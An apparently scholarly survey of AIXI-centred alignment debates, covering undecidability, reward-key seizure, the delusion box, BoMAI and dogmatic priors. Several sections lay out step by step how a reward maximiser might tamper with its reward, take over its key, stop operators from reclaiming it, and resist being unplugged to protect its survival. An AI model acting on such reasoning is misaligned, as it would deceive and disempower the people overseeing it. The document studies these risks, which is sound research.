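One common reply to impossibility results is that they concern arbitrary programs, whereas a designer can choose which program to write. This works well against arguments from the halting problem. Suppose a method could decide whether any given AI would ever do something harmful. You could use it on an AI whose instructions were "run program q, and if q ever stops, do something harmful" to find out whether q stops, but no method can do that for every q. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use this kind of reasoning in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They add that one can still construct an endless list of provably aligned AIs. Similarly, programmers can easily prove that a loop counting down from ten will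 end, even though they can't settle halting for every program.

The reply does not work against Legg's theorem about proof, which covers every predictor above the limit, even if its designer set out to make its predictive power provable. To get around the theorem, a designer has to prove something other than extreme predictive power.

According to Hibbard, Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to prove only that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed itself, not what it could achieve in the world. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves and always plays the move that its search scores highest, but may have no idea which moves it will make against a strong opponent or whether it will win.

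Hibbard was not persuaded. He argued that intentions have to be implemented in the physical world, so anyone who can't prove that the AI will achieve a constraint on the world can't prove a constraint on its intentions either. He is right that a proof about code assumes that the hardware works and that nobody tampers with it, but that is a much smaller assumption than assuming the AI will succeed in what it attempts. For example, the proof about legal moves requires working chips, but it holds even if the program loses every game.

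A more serious difficulty for Yudkowsky is that good intentions don't guarantee good results. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease could still misjudge a drug and kill the patients. His 2001 definition of Friendly AI was about actions that benefit people, so a proof that an AI is Friendly would have to cover the consequences of its actions. Proving that an AI's goals stay the same is a more modest aim, and it's useful only if someone has written down the right goals first.

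Supporters of proof worried that small chances of error would accumulate as an AI rewrote itself. If each rewrite has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goals, and no version repairs an earlier version's mistake, the goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. Testing one version thoroughly does little to reduce this risk, whereas a proof that every permitted rewrite preserves the goals would cover them all.

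Readers who went back to the blog proof ten years later treated it as flawed, although the published theorems do not depend on it. It is unclear how far Legg accepted Yudkowsky's answer. By 2008 he was making a different case on Overcoming Bias. He thought that a small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods was unlikely to finish first. His own aim, he wrote, was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", even if that meant settling for a machine that was still quite likely to be dangerous. In 2009 he suggested that the Singularity Institute should back several promising teams instead of betting on one provably correct design. These objections concern time and strategy, and they would apply even if a proof were possible. Legg seems to have stopped relying on the claim that a proof was impossible, but this does not mean he agreed that Yudkowsky's proof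 could be found.

### Do people escape these limits?

Legg and Yudkowsky had already discussed a related question on the AGI list in 2003. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". The statement is true, but the system cannot prove it. Some people take this to show that humans can recognise truths that no machine can.

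Yudkowsky had said there was a fair task that people could do but AIXI-tl, Hutter's bounded agent, could not. Legg guessed that the task might be to judge a series of mathematical statements, some of them like Gödel's, with a reward for each correct answer. He suspected, correctly, that Yudkowsky had a different task in mind.

Yudkowsky replied that Gödel's theorem gives people no such advantage. We know only that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true, and the system can prove that conditional too. People accept that the system is consistent because nobody has found a contradiction so far. This is a generalisation from experience, and a machine can make it too. If AIXI-tl were punished for getting a Gödel statement wrong, he expected it to work out a more complicated rule that gave the right answers.

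He even thought that AIXI-tl would do far better than people at a fair version of Legg's test. Someone who had learned to answer "true" whenever a statement looked Gödelian would probably also answer "true" to a statement constructed around their own reasoning, which would make that statement false.

The limit m in Legg's theorem is the same for a human mathematician who works within a formal system as for a computer that uses that system. Both can still become confident that a predictor works by testing it on many sequences, but without a proof they don't have the guarantee that Yudkowsky wanted for an AI.

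### Can a program outgrow its own complexity?

If powerful predictors have to be complex, perhaps an AI that starts with a short program can never become very powerful. Yudkowsky discussed an argument of this kind in his 2008 post *Complexity and Intelligence*. It concerns a closed system, meaning a program that receives no input and has no source of true randomness. Everything that such a program ever does follows from its original code, so its Kolmogorov complexity cannot grow. (To describe its state at one particular moment you also have to say which moment, but even for step 10^30 that takes only a hundred bits or so.)

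The next step in the argument is based on the halting problem. A program that can correctly decide, for every program up to some size, whether it halts must have roughly that complexity or more. An AI sealed in a box cannot increase its complexity, so supposedly it cannot improve itself and must take in data from outside to become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky accepted both mathematical facts but rejected the conclusion. Certain abilities do require high complexity, but raising a program's complexity won't necessarily give it those abilities. The quickest way to raise it is to add random bits, which don't make the program any better at mathematics.

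A low-complexity program can also contain a great deal of ability. Yudkowsky imagined a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves and a civilisation spreads between galaxies. The civilisation and everything it learns have a complexity of 400 bits, because the program generates all of it. One mind within it would have a far higher complexity, because locating it takes extra bits, yet the civilisation is more capable than any one of its members.

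Yudkowsky also pointed out that the halting result sets only an upper limit, and that real programs would fall far short of it. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer whose size we can measure by its number of internal states. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine solved the halting problem for every machine of up to 50 states.

Observing the outside world would not generally lift the limit. With enough memory, a closed system could work through every observation it might make and its own reaction to each. Real observations would show it which of these worlds it was in, but they would not teach it mathematics that it could not have worked out without them. The exception is an outside signal that happens to give correct answers to the halting problem, and the system would have to trust that signal without being able to check it. Yudkowsky granted that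 a closed system could never solve some problems, such as finding the greatest number of steps that a 100-state machine can take before it halts.

Most of this argument assumes unlimited memory and time. An AI on an ordinary computer would gain a lot from reading a textbook, because the textbook would save it work it could never finish alone. The post refutes the claim that low complexity prevents self-improvement, but it doesn't show that a sealed AI on real hardware would improve quickly.

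It also shows that a program's length is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to predict. We could have the whole 400-bit program for Yudkowsky's universe and still not know what its inhabitants would do, unless we ran the program or found a proof.

### Prediction as a contest

A program's behaviour is harder still to predict if the program responds to the predictions. Hibbard studied this with a game between a predictor and an "evader". In each round, both choose a bit after seeing all of the other's earlier choices. The predictor wins if the bits match, and the evader wins if they differ.

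He proved that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that eventually wins every round against any evader within the limit. The predictor simulates every possible evader program up to a length that increases as the game goes on. It discards those that disagree with the evader's choices so far and uses the first one left to predict the next bit. Flipping the predictor's output turns it into an evader that eventually beats every predictor within the limit. So whichever side has enough extra computing power to simulate all its possible opponents wins.

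True randomness is a partial defence, because a player who flips a fair coin wins half the rounds whatever the opponent does. Numbers that only look random, like those most computers produce, would not protect a player from an opponent with enough computing power.

The proof needs enormous resources, so Hibbard also ran experiments with simple programs that recorded their opponent's habits in lookup tables. Both sides normally began with tables of the same size. A table grew when its owner won a round and shrank when its owner lost. Hibbard added occasional random choices so the game would not keep repeating the same outcome. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the table space and kept it. When he made the random choices more frequent, neither side could keep all the space.

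The rules largely produce this result, because each win makes the next one easier. The experiments are better evidence about contests in which winners gain resources than about prediction in general. Hibbard thought that markets, war and politics were contests of this kind, and feared that AI would give control to a small group of people. He suggested that the same mechanism might explain why income inequality had grown since the information economy began, but his experiments did not test that.

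Someone who tries to forecast an AI that is avoiding prediction is playing Hibbard's game, and will probably lose if the AI has much more computing power. If Omega predicts by simulation, it would need more computing power than whatever it predicts. Proving something about the evader's behaviour does not require more computing power than the evader has. Someone with far too little to guess its next bit can still read its code and prove that it will always choose the opposite of whatever it expects the predictor to choose.

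## Does AIXI's definition tell us how it would treat its users?

AIXI is defined by a single formula, so it should be a good test of whether we can predict an agent's behavior from its definition. In 2003 Yudkowsky used it to test Goertzel on the AGI list, asking Goertzel to imagine applying his safety plan to AIXI. If the plan would lead to AIXI wiping out humanity and Goertzel had not noticed, Yudkowsky wanted him to count this as a "practice loss" and admit that he was not yet ready to build a machine more intelligent than people. Goertzel could keep working on Novamente in the meantime. Yudkowsky said he had one practice loss himself.

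He illustrated this kind of failure with a programmer who builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation pays. While the AI depends on the programmer, cooperation does pay, and the lessons seem to work. Later, when the AI is far more intelligent, it offers to design a better antibiotic if the programmer lets it experiment with proteins. A year later, the solar system is "pure computronium", or matter rearranged to do computing.

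Yudkowsky chose AIXI because its definition is complete, so nobody can defend it by promising to add a missing part. He complained that Hibbard, when told that reward alone would not make an AI friendly, had replied that Yudkowsky was overlooking an algorithm for working out which earlier actions had earned a reward.

Goertzel declined the test. He had not thought hard about AIXI, and he didn't think that missing a flaw in it would show much about Novamente, which his team understood far better. His reply may be a fair defence of his own work, but it isn't evidence about whether AIXI would harm its users.

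### Why AIXI might seize its reward

Suppose AIXI runs in a laboratory where an operator watches its work and presses a key when the work is good. Each press sends it a reward of 1. The argument that this ends badly goes as follows:

1. AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, and the reward is a number in its input. Its formula gives no value to anything else.
2. At first AIXI cannot reach the key, so it earns the most by doing good work.
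3. AIXI learns from experience that its reward depends on the key.
4. It works out that pressing the key itself, or sending a signal down the wire, would earn the same reward.
5. When it can do so safely, it takes control of the key and stops people from taking it back.

In one popular version, AIXI gets rid of all the humans and puts a brick on the button.

Good behaviour early on is no evidence against this. Some people expected a sensible AI to ask for permission before doing anything its users might dislike. AIXI might well ask while the users could still punish it, because asking would protect its reward, but later it could protect its reward by preventing the punishment instead.

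The argument assumes that AIXI has a correct model of its reward channel, which is not certain. An honest operator's behaviour fits two hypotheses equally well: the "task" hypothesis, that good work produces reward directly, and the "key" hypothesis, that a keypress produces it. The hypotheses make different predictions only when the operator slips and presses the key after bad work. If the task hypothesis gives each slip a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the key hypothesis predicts it almost perfectly because AIXI's camera shows the operator's hand, then ten slips multiply the odds in favour of the key hypothesis by about 10^30. That is enough to make up for a program that is 100 bits longer.

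But AIXI also needs to predict what would happen if it pressed the key itself, which it has never done. Perhaps only the operator's presses count, or perhaps tampering would lead to disaster. Hutter's theorem about AIXI's forecasts covers only the actions it actually takes, so it doesn't guarantee that AIXI would predict this correctly. The usual defence is that a program describing a key and a wire needs extra bits to treat AIXI's own presses differently, so the prior favours the version in which tampering works, but this depends on the choice of universal machine.

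Even with a correct model, AIXI would not always attempt a takeover. Suppose honest work yields an average reward of 0.6 per step, while a takeover yields nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step if it succeeds or 0 if it fails. With 20 steps left, honest work yields 12 and a successful takeover only 10. With 1,000 steps left, honest work yields 600 and a successful takeover 990, so AIXI should attempt one if it puts its chance of success above about 61 per cent.

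People have also disagreed about what AIXI would do once it had the key. One view is that it would just sit there pressing it, since no plan can earn more than the maximum. On the other view, AIXI would still have to worry about losing the key. If it expects a million more steps, raising its chance of keeping the key from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth 9,000 units of reward. A contributor to Less Wrong imagined an asteroid that would destroy AIXI's computer in 2036. AIXI would have a reason to build a rocket and deflect it, and then go back to enjoying its reward. Someone who planned to unplug the computer would be a similar threat. This seems right to me as a reading of the formula, provided that AIXI connects the loss of the computer with the loss of its reward. (Whether it can do so is a separate problem, since AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world.)

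### What Hutter said

Hutter had considered part of this argument in his 2005 book on AIXI. He warned that an intelligent enough agent might get more reward by psychologically manipulating the people who train it, or by making threats. He thought any successful AI would cause this problem. He then considered the case where there are no people to manipulate and the reward serves the agent's survival. AIXI might then hack into its reward directly, but he expected that it "will probably resist this kind of manipulation", because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs.

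Hutter's point holds in some cases. A robot whose reward is the charge in its battery might average 0.6 per step by looking after the battery, or 600 over 1,000 steps. If it faked a full reading and stopped recharging, it might earn 1 per step for only 50 steps before running down, so it should resist doing that. But it could also fake the reading and keep recharging, which would earn nearly 1,000. Drug users often lose the ability to look after themselves, but a machine that changes one number in its input need not lose any other ability.

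The disagreement went back further. In April 2002 Hutter invited the everything-list to discuss his theory, and Dai replied the next day. Dai later recalled raising the reward argument with Hutter that year and getting no answer. According to a later account, Hutter said at a conference in 2010 that he could prove AIXI would not tamper with its reward in some cases, but not all.

In 2012, Yudkowsky replied to criticism of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realised, after discussion with people from the institute, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". When a reader who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

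Carl Shulman, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, remembered overhearing a similar conversation in which the other person objected at first and later agreed, but that person was Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose research group Hutter had developed AIXI. Yudkowsky agreed that Hutter's denial should be public. He thought Hutter had probably accepted the argument and later talked himself out of it, but acknowledged that his own memory could be wrong. He also recalled that Hutter had responded to the worry by inventing a version of AIXI that discounted the future so heavily that it would stay in its box pressing the button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds.

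Nobody in the exchange produced a record of the original conversation, so we can't tell whose memory is right. Hutter's book shows that he took the manipulation of people seriously and doubted that AIXI would hack its reward, which is compatible with either man's account. Even if Hutter did agree, his agreement would not have proved how AIXI would behave.

### The demand for a proof

Some critics wanted a mathematical proof that AIXI would do something evil. A commenter on Less Wrong pointed out that Yudkowsky had had nine years since 2003 to produce one, and wrote that such a proof would instantly change their opinion of him and his colleagues.

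A defender replied that proving AIXI would do what people don't want requires a formal definition of what people want, which nobody has. This is a weak excuse, because proving that AIXI would take control of its own reward doesn't require a theory of human values, and most readers could decide whether they would like that outcome.

Another contributor tried to supply the argument by describing a robot that earns reward when its camera shows a happy puppy. In a bare laboratory, the robot earns the most by following a puppy around. If it has a printer and tape, it can earn more by printing a picture of a happy puppy and taping it over the lens.

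Critics answered that the formal model has no action called "change the input wires". They compared AIXI with a program that searches for a proof of a theorem, which can't switch to an easier theorem because it searches only for proofs of the one it was given. The comparison doesn't address the puppy example, in which the robot keeps the same reward function and changes only what reaches its camera. An ordinary action such as moving an arm can do that. But the critics were right that nobody had yet represented the camera, the tape and the wire mathematically.

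### The delusion box

The AI researchers Ring and Orseau had published such a model in 2011, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change those observations. At the start the box changes nothing. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about AIXI and its reward channel some years earlier.

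For an agent like AIXI, the reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. On a scale where the highest possible reward is 1, using the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), if we assume that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box once

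P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is about 71 per cent if honest work earns 0.6 and about 91 per cent if it earns 0.9. These are upper limits, so the agent may start using the box earlier.

This proves the easy half of the reward argument. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument requires, but they do not show that AIXI would explore that much. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs.

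They also considered agents with other aims. An agent that seeks a fixed goal uses the box if its observations alone determine whether it has reached the goal, because it can make the box produce the right ones. An agent that wants to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it can learn more from the world than from observations it makes up. This doesn't make it safe, because it might experiment on people to learn more.

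The agents so far could not die, but Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to zero. The original agent can keep its reward at 1 for as long as its program survives, and the box still lets through information about real dangers. The best possible reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

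Hutter had expected concern for survival to stop AIXI from hacking its reward. In this model the agent protects its survival and still hacks its reward. But the model contains no people, and a concern for survival could affect them in very different ways. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The definition of the agent doesn't determine which of these works best, because that depends on the agent's situation.

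### Can a different design avoid this?

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that designers do without a reward signal. His "observation-utility maximiser" scores possible futures with a utility function that the designers supply. His "value learner" starts out uncertain about which utility function is right and learns from evidence. Welch (2011), writing in an online discussion group, agreed that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would tamper with its reward, but thought that any working version of Dewey's agents would also have to be a reward maximiser.

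Welch is right that all these agents calculate a number for each plan and choose the plan with the highest number, but the number can measure different things. AIXI scores a plan by the reward it expects to receive. An agent that instead scored a plan by whether there will be a happy puppy would gain nothing by taping a photograph over its camera.

To build that agent, someone has to connect the score to actual puppies. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes defining the utility function on the agent's model of its environment. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems anyway, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. AIXI poses a further problem because the programs in its formula only have to produce the right inputs. They may represent the world as atoms, as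 fields or in some way that no person would recognise, so AIXI's designers would not know which part of a program represented a puppy.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keep the reward but limit what the agent can gain from power. They accept the argument about AIXI almost as critics made it. They expect the hypothesis that rewards come from a certain key to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually, because it is true. If AIXI could then take over the world and give itself the maximum reward, they argue, it would do so. Hutter had called these "mainly open questions" nine years earlier, so he seems to have moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. The argument about AIXI is still informal, and they say only that AIXI is "likely" to learn the truth about its rewards.

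Their own agent, BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), works in episodes inside a sealed room with a human operator, and each episode ends when the operator leaves the room. BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until that episode is over, so taking over the world would not increase that reward.

BoMAI also has to explore, and exploring at random could be dangerous, so in some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls towards zero and that BoMAI learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. They assume that the true environment is among BoMAI's hypotheses, which makes the agent far too demanding to run.

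The safety result also depends on the prior. BoMAI might wrongly believe that its reward depends on events outside the room after the episode, and its observations inside the room might never contradict this. Cohen and colleagues use a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they need, and they assume that modelling those extra outside events takes more memory. Even then, they prove only that BoMAI will eventually have the right belief. The prize-winning objections in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the design, included one by Dai that won $120 and concerned simulated aliens whose predictions have a short description.

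### A prior that can make AIXI do almost anything

Everyone in these arguments assumed that AIXI would end up with roughly correct beliefs about its options, but whether it does can depend on the universal machine that defines its prior.

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) noticed a version of this problem in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They scored an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Hibbard chose one environment and built a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. All the machine's other programs have to start with a long row of zeros. If the row has 11 zeros, the other environments together get less than a thousandth of the total weight, so an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the environment Hibbard chose.

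Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can determine AIXI's actions in the same way. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a program can compute, and any small positive number ε, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε, on a scale from 0 (no further reward) to 1 (the maximum reward from then on).

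They call it the "dogmatic prior". To build it, start with any ordinary universal prior, written ξ, and a policy π. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it zero reward forever. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The prior still gives every computable environment some weight, because ξ does, but it puts most of its weight on one that punishes any departure from π.

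Suppose AIXI has two buttons. The left one pays 0.3 at every step and the right one pays 1, though AIXI doesn't know this yet. Let π be "always press left" and let ε be 0.1. The weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.05 for ξ, so AIXI gives ν a probability of 10/11 and ξ a probability of 1/11. Once it has learned what the left button pays, its choice looks like this:

| Action | If ν is right (10/11) | If ξ is right (1/11) | Expected value |
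|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.09 |

AIXI presses left. After a thousand presses it still believes in ν as strongly as before, because ν and ξ make the same predictions about the left button. Only pressing right could show that ν is wrong, but AIXI expects pressing right to ruin it, so it may press left forever and earn less than a third of what it could have.

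AIXI will reconsider only if the left button starts to give very little reward. If it expects just 0.05 from that button, trying the right one may be worth the risk.

The policy can be far more complicated than "always press left". It could obey the operators and never touch the reward key, or deceive them and seize the key. If AIXI expects the policy to earn more than ε, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it. AIXI's definition therefore doesn't determine how it would treat its users until someone specifies the machine.

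This doesn't give designers an easy way to make AIXI safe. To make it dogmatically obedient, they would first have to write a complete program for an obedient agent, which they could run without AIXI.

If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, a different universal prior can make it indifferent between all its actions. Leike and Hutter built a machine that treats the start of each program as a secret key with one bit for each step of AIXI's life. If the bit is 1, the machine swaps the left and right buttons at that step. Every key has the same weight, so pressing either button has the same expected result. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how its programmers tell it to break ties.

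### Why the usual guarantees do not help

These priors are universal in the full technical sense, even though they may look like cheating. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) compared Solomonoff's definition with a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses that a machine can approximate from below. The two were already known to agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved that they give exactly the same set of priors, as long as a program can also approximate the weights from below. Any reweighting of the mixture that meets this condition is therefore the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

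The invariance theorem doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior either. It limits only the extra prediction errors that a change of machine can cause, and the AIXI with two buttons easily stays within that limit. While it presses left, it makes the same forecasts of what it will see as an AIXI that uses ξ. It is mistaken about the right button, which it never presses, so it never observes anything that would reveal the mistake.

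A predictor can recover from a bad prior because its beliefs don't affect what it observes next, but AIXI may not, because its beliefs affect which observations it gets. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half.

This failure occurs only if AIXI cares about future rewards. If it considers only the next reward in the prediction task, a threat of later punishment has no effect and it predicts well. It can also do well if it looks far enough ahead and every environment it considers allows recovery from any mistake, because no punishment would then be permanent. But AIXI considers every computable environment, including many with permanent traps.

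The researcher Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more than AIXI. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior. But two of its properties are not reassuring for people who have to work near it. It has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet the performance standard by falling into a trap, because no action available there could earn more reward.

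AIXI's remaining general guarantee was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. For example, "always press right" cannot do at least as well as "always press left" in every environment, because in one environment pressing left at the first step earns 1 forever and pressing right earns 0 forever. The same argument applies to any two policies that differ. At a point where they choose differently, we can describe an environment that rewards one choice and punishes the other. A program for this environment always exists, because it needs to contain only the history up to that point and one action.

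AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence if AIXI and the measure use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter note that for some machines, doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the machine.

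### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a perverse machine. On a reasonable one, "the key controls the reward" should have a shorter program than "the key controls the reward, except that tampering leads to zero reward forever". If the exception takes 40 extra bits, the second hypothesis gets about a trillionth of the first one's weight, and AIXI would almost ignore it. The argument that AIXI would seize its reward may therefore be right for every reasonable machine. To check this, we need to know what makes a machine reasonable.

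One idea is to require that the machine and a familiar one can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter calculated these lengths for their bad machines. With ε at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only about four extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and a policy like "always press left" has a very short description. A limit on these lengths would therefore rule out complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones. It would also leave open which familiar machine to start from.

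In work published in 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid starting from any particular machine. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely when one can imitate the other with a short program. If the process settled down, the machines it visited most often would be the natural ones, but Müller found that it never does. Leike and Hutter called the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful.

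Hibbard suggested giving up some generality. He would describe environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers describe much of the physical world, and set a minimum program length so that no single environment could dominate the prior. This would exclude the trick with the one-bit program, but the prior would no longer be neutral, because it would rely on our judgement about which worlds are realistic.

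In 2015 Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight. The 2026 theorems on approximating the universal prior and on neural networks do not provide one, because they leave the choice of machine open. Musat's result, for example, concerns functions so complex that a fixed difference in program length no longer matters, but in the two-button example a difference of about four bits was enough to determine what AIXI did for the rest of its lifetime.

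## Why was AIXI-tl said to fail against its own copy?

In February 2003 Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI-tl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, would sometimes fail even by its own standard, which is reward. His claim was separate from the argument about AIXI's reward key, which concerned what AIXI would do to people. He told the AGI list that he knew of a fair, physically possible task, similar to important real-world situations, that people could solve with a kind of reasoning AIXI-tl cannot do.

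Goertzel replied that he didn't see this and didn't believe it. Readers on Less Wrong later remembered the task as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent plays against an exact copy of itself and defects because it does not recognise the symmetry. Legg had wrongly guessed that the task was a Gödel test. Yudkowsky called AIXI "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power, since it can't even recognise itself in a mirror.

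### The dilemma against a copy

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Say you play one round against your copy for these rewards, and the copy faces the same table from its own side:

| Your reward | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Suppose you treat your copy's move as independent of your choice, and think it will cooperate with probability q. On average, you get 3q if you cooperate and 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, if you defect, so defecting is always better by 1. Your copy makes the same calculation, so you both defect and get 1 each.

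But if the copy is exact and sees what you see, it will make the same choice as you. Only two of the four outcomes are then possible, and you get 3 if you both cooperate and 1 if you both defect. Cooperating can be better even if the copy is imperfect. If it matches your choice with probability s, you get 3s on average by cooperating and s + 4(1 − s) by defecting, so cooperating is better whenever s is above two thirds.

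Causal and evidential decision theory both consider only your own payoff here, but they differ over whether your choice counts as evidence about the copy's. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, and since your move doesn't cause the copy's move, it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory picks the action that is evidence of the best outcome for you, so it recommends cooperating.

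### Golden correlations

Yudkowsky told Goertzel that as soon as he read AIXI's definition, he saw that it could not handle "Golden correlations", a term he had explained to only two other people. He argued that Goertzel could see that the task broke AIXI-tl and could take this as a sign that there was a real theory behind it. He added that AIXI had the same trouble with many other problems that would be much harder to describe.

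He expanded on this in a reply to Dai on the same list. His "Golden Law", named after the Golden Rule, holds that similar decision processes give correlated results even when they run far apart. Two calculators working out 7 × 8 will show the same number although neither affects the other. In *Status of Superrationality*, a message to another mailing list that May, Yudkowsky (2003) turned this into advice to choose as if you were setting the result of the calculation itself, wherever it runs, and not only the behaviour of your own body. He thought Dai had an even simpler version, which was to compare how good the whole multiverse would be given that you choose A with how good it would be given that you choose B.

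In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this amounts to what Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality, which means cooperating because anyone who reasons as you do will reach the same answer. Dai pointed out that game theorists did not generally accept superrationality. Hal Finney, another contributor, thought they agreed that cooperating is irrational even though it leads to a better result, and he compared the case to Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky replied that game theory had not caught up yet, and that his answers were the ones "any sane non-game-theorist would take".

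Readers can judge his challenge without settling what "rational" means, because he had said that only reward would count. Two copies get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The remaining step is to show that AIXI-tl would defect.

### Can AIXI represent its copy?

Each hypothesis in AIXI's formula is a program that takes AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards. None of these programs can contain a copy of AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable. AIXI-tl is computable, but it is far too slow for the programs it consults to simulate. Even with l at 100 bits, a copy of AIXI-tl takes over 10^30 times as many steps to choose a move as any of those programs may use to predict it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as a general weakness of such models, which require the agent to be larger than its environment and made of different stuff from what it reasons about.

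People can't simulate their own brains either, but they don't need to. A person can reason that their copy is going through the same steps and will reach the same decision, just as you can expect two copies of a program to print the same thing from the same input even if you have never read the code. AIXI's hypotheses cannot express this reasoning, because they describe how the world responds to an action but not the thing that chose the action.

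However, AIXI has a hypothesis that would work almost as well, a very short program that takes AIXI's move and outputs the same move for the other player. This program wrongly treats the copy as a mirror that responds instantly to AIXI, but it predicts every round correctly. If AIXI gives the mirror program probability p and otherwise expects an opponent whose move is independent of its own, cooperating is better in a single round when p is above one third.

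AIXI cannot represent its copy, but this doesn't prove that it will defect. Before the first round AIXI has no evidence about its opponent, so its choice depends on how the prior divides weight between opponents that mirror it and other opponents. That division depends on the universal machine used to define the prior.

### Could it learn from repeated play?

If two AIXIs play many rounds and remember all of them, they have the same history, so they always make the same move and the mirror program is never wrong. Since that program's loss is zero, dominance limits AIXI's total loss in predicting the other player to about the program's length. If the program is 30 bits long, AIXI will predict its copy almost perfectly after a modest number of rounds.

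The difficulty is that prediction alone might not be enough. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the hypothesis "it copies my move" and the hypothesis "it always defects" fit equally well. To tell them apart AIXI has to cooperate at least once. Suppose these are its only hypotheses, with probability p on the mirror, and N rounds are left. If AIXI tries cooperating and the mirror hypothesis is true, it gets 3 in every remaining round. If the opponent always defects, AIXI loses one round and then goes back to getting 1. The experiment is worth making when

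p × 3N + (1 − p)(N − 1) > N, which simplifies to p > 1/(2N + 1).

With 90 rounds left, a probability of about 0.6 per cent is enough to justify trying cooperation. The copy makes the same calculation and cooperates in the same round, so both get 3 and drop the hypothesis that the other always defects.

AIXI can therefore learn to cooperate with its copy, although its reason for cooperating is false. But a dogmatic prior of the kind Leike and Hutter built could stop it from ever trying.

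AIXI-tl has a further problem because it acts only on reward estimates that it can prove are not too high. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a repeated game in which the player sees a random-looking string of 512 bits and presses 0 or 1. The player then sees a shorter string that a standard scrambling function turns into the long one. Pressing 1 always pays a dollar, whatever the strings are, so a person would soon just press 1. AIXI-tl may never find a proof that pressing 1 is worth much, however often it has paid. If so, AIXI-tl could fail to learn from repeated play even when it has no copy to reason about.

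The mirror hypothesis also cannot be used to predict when it will fail. If the experimenters announce that they have replaced the copy with a machine that always defects, a person who knew why the moves used to match will defect at once. AIXI might infer the announcement's meaning from other experience, but the hypothesis "it copies my move" does not imply that replacing the other player's hardware should matter.

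### Is the comparison with people fair?

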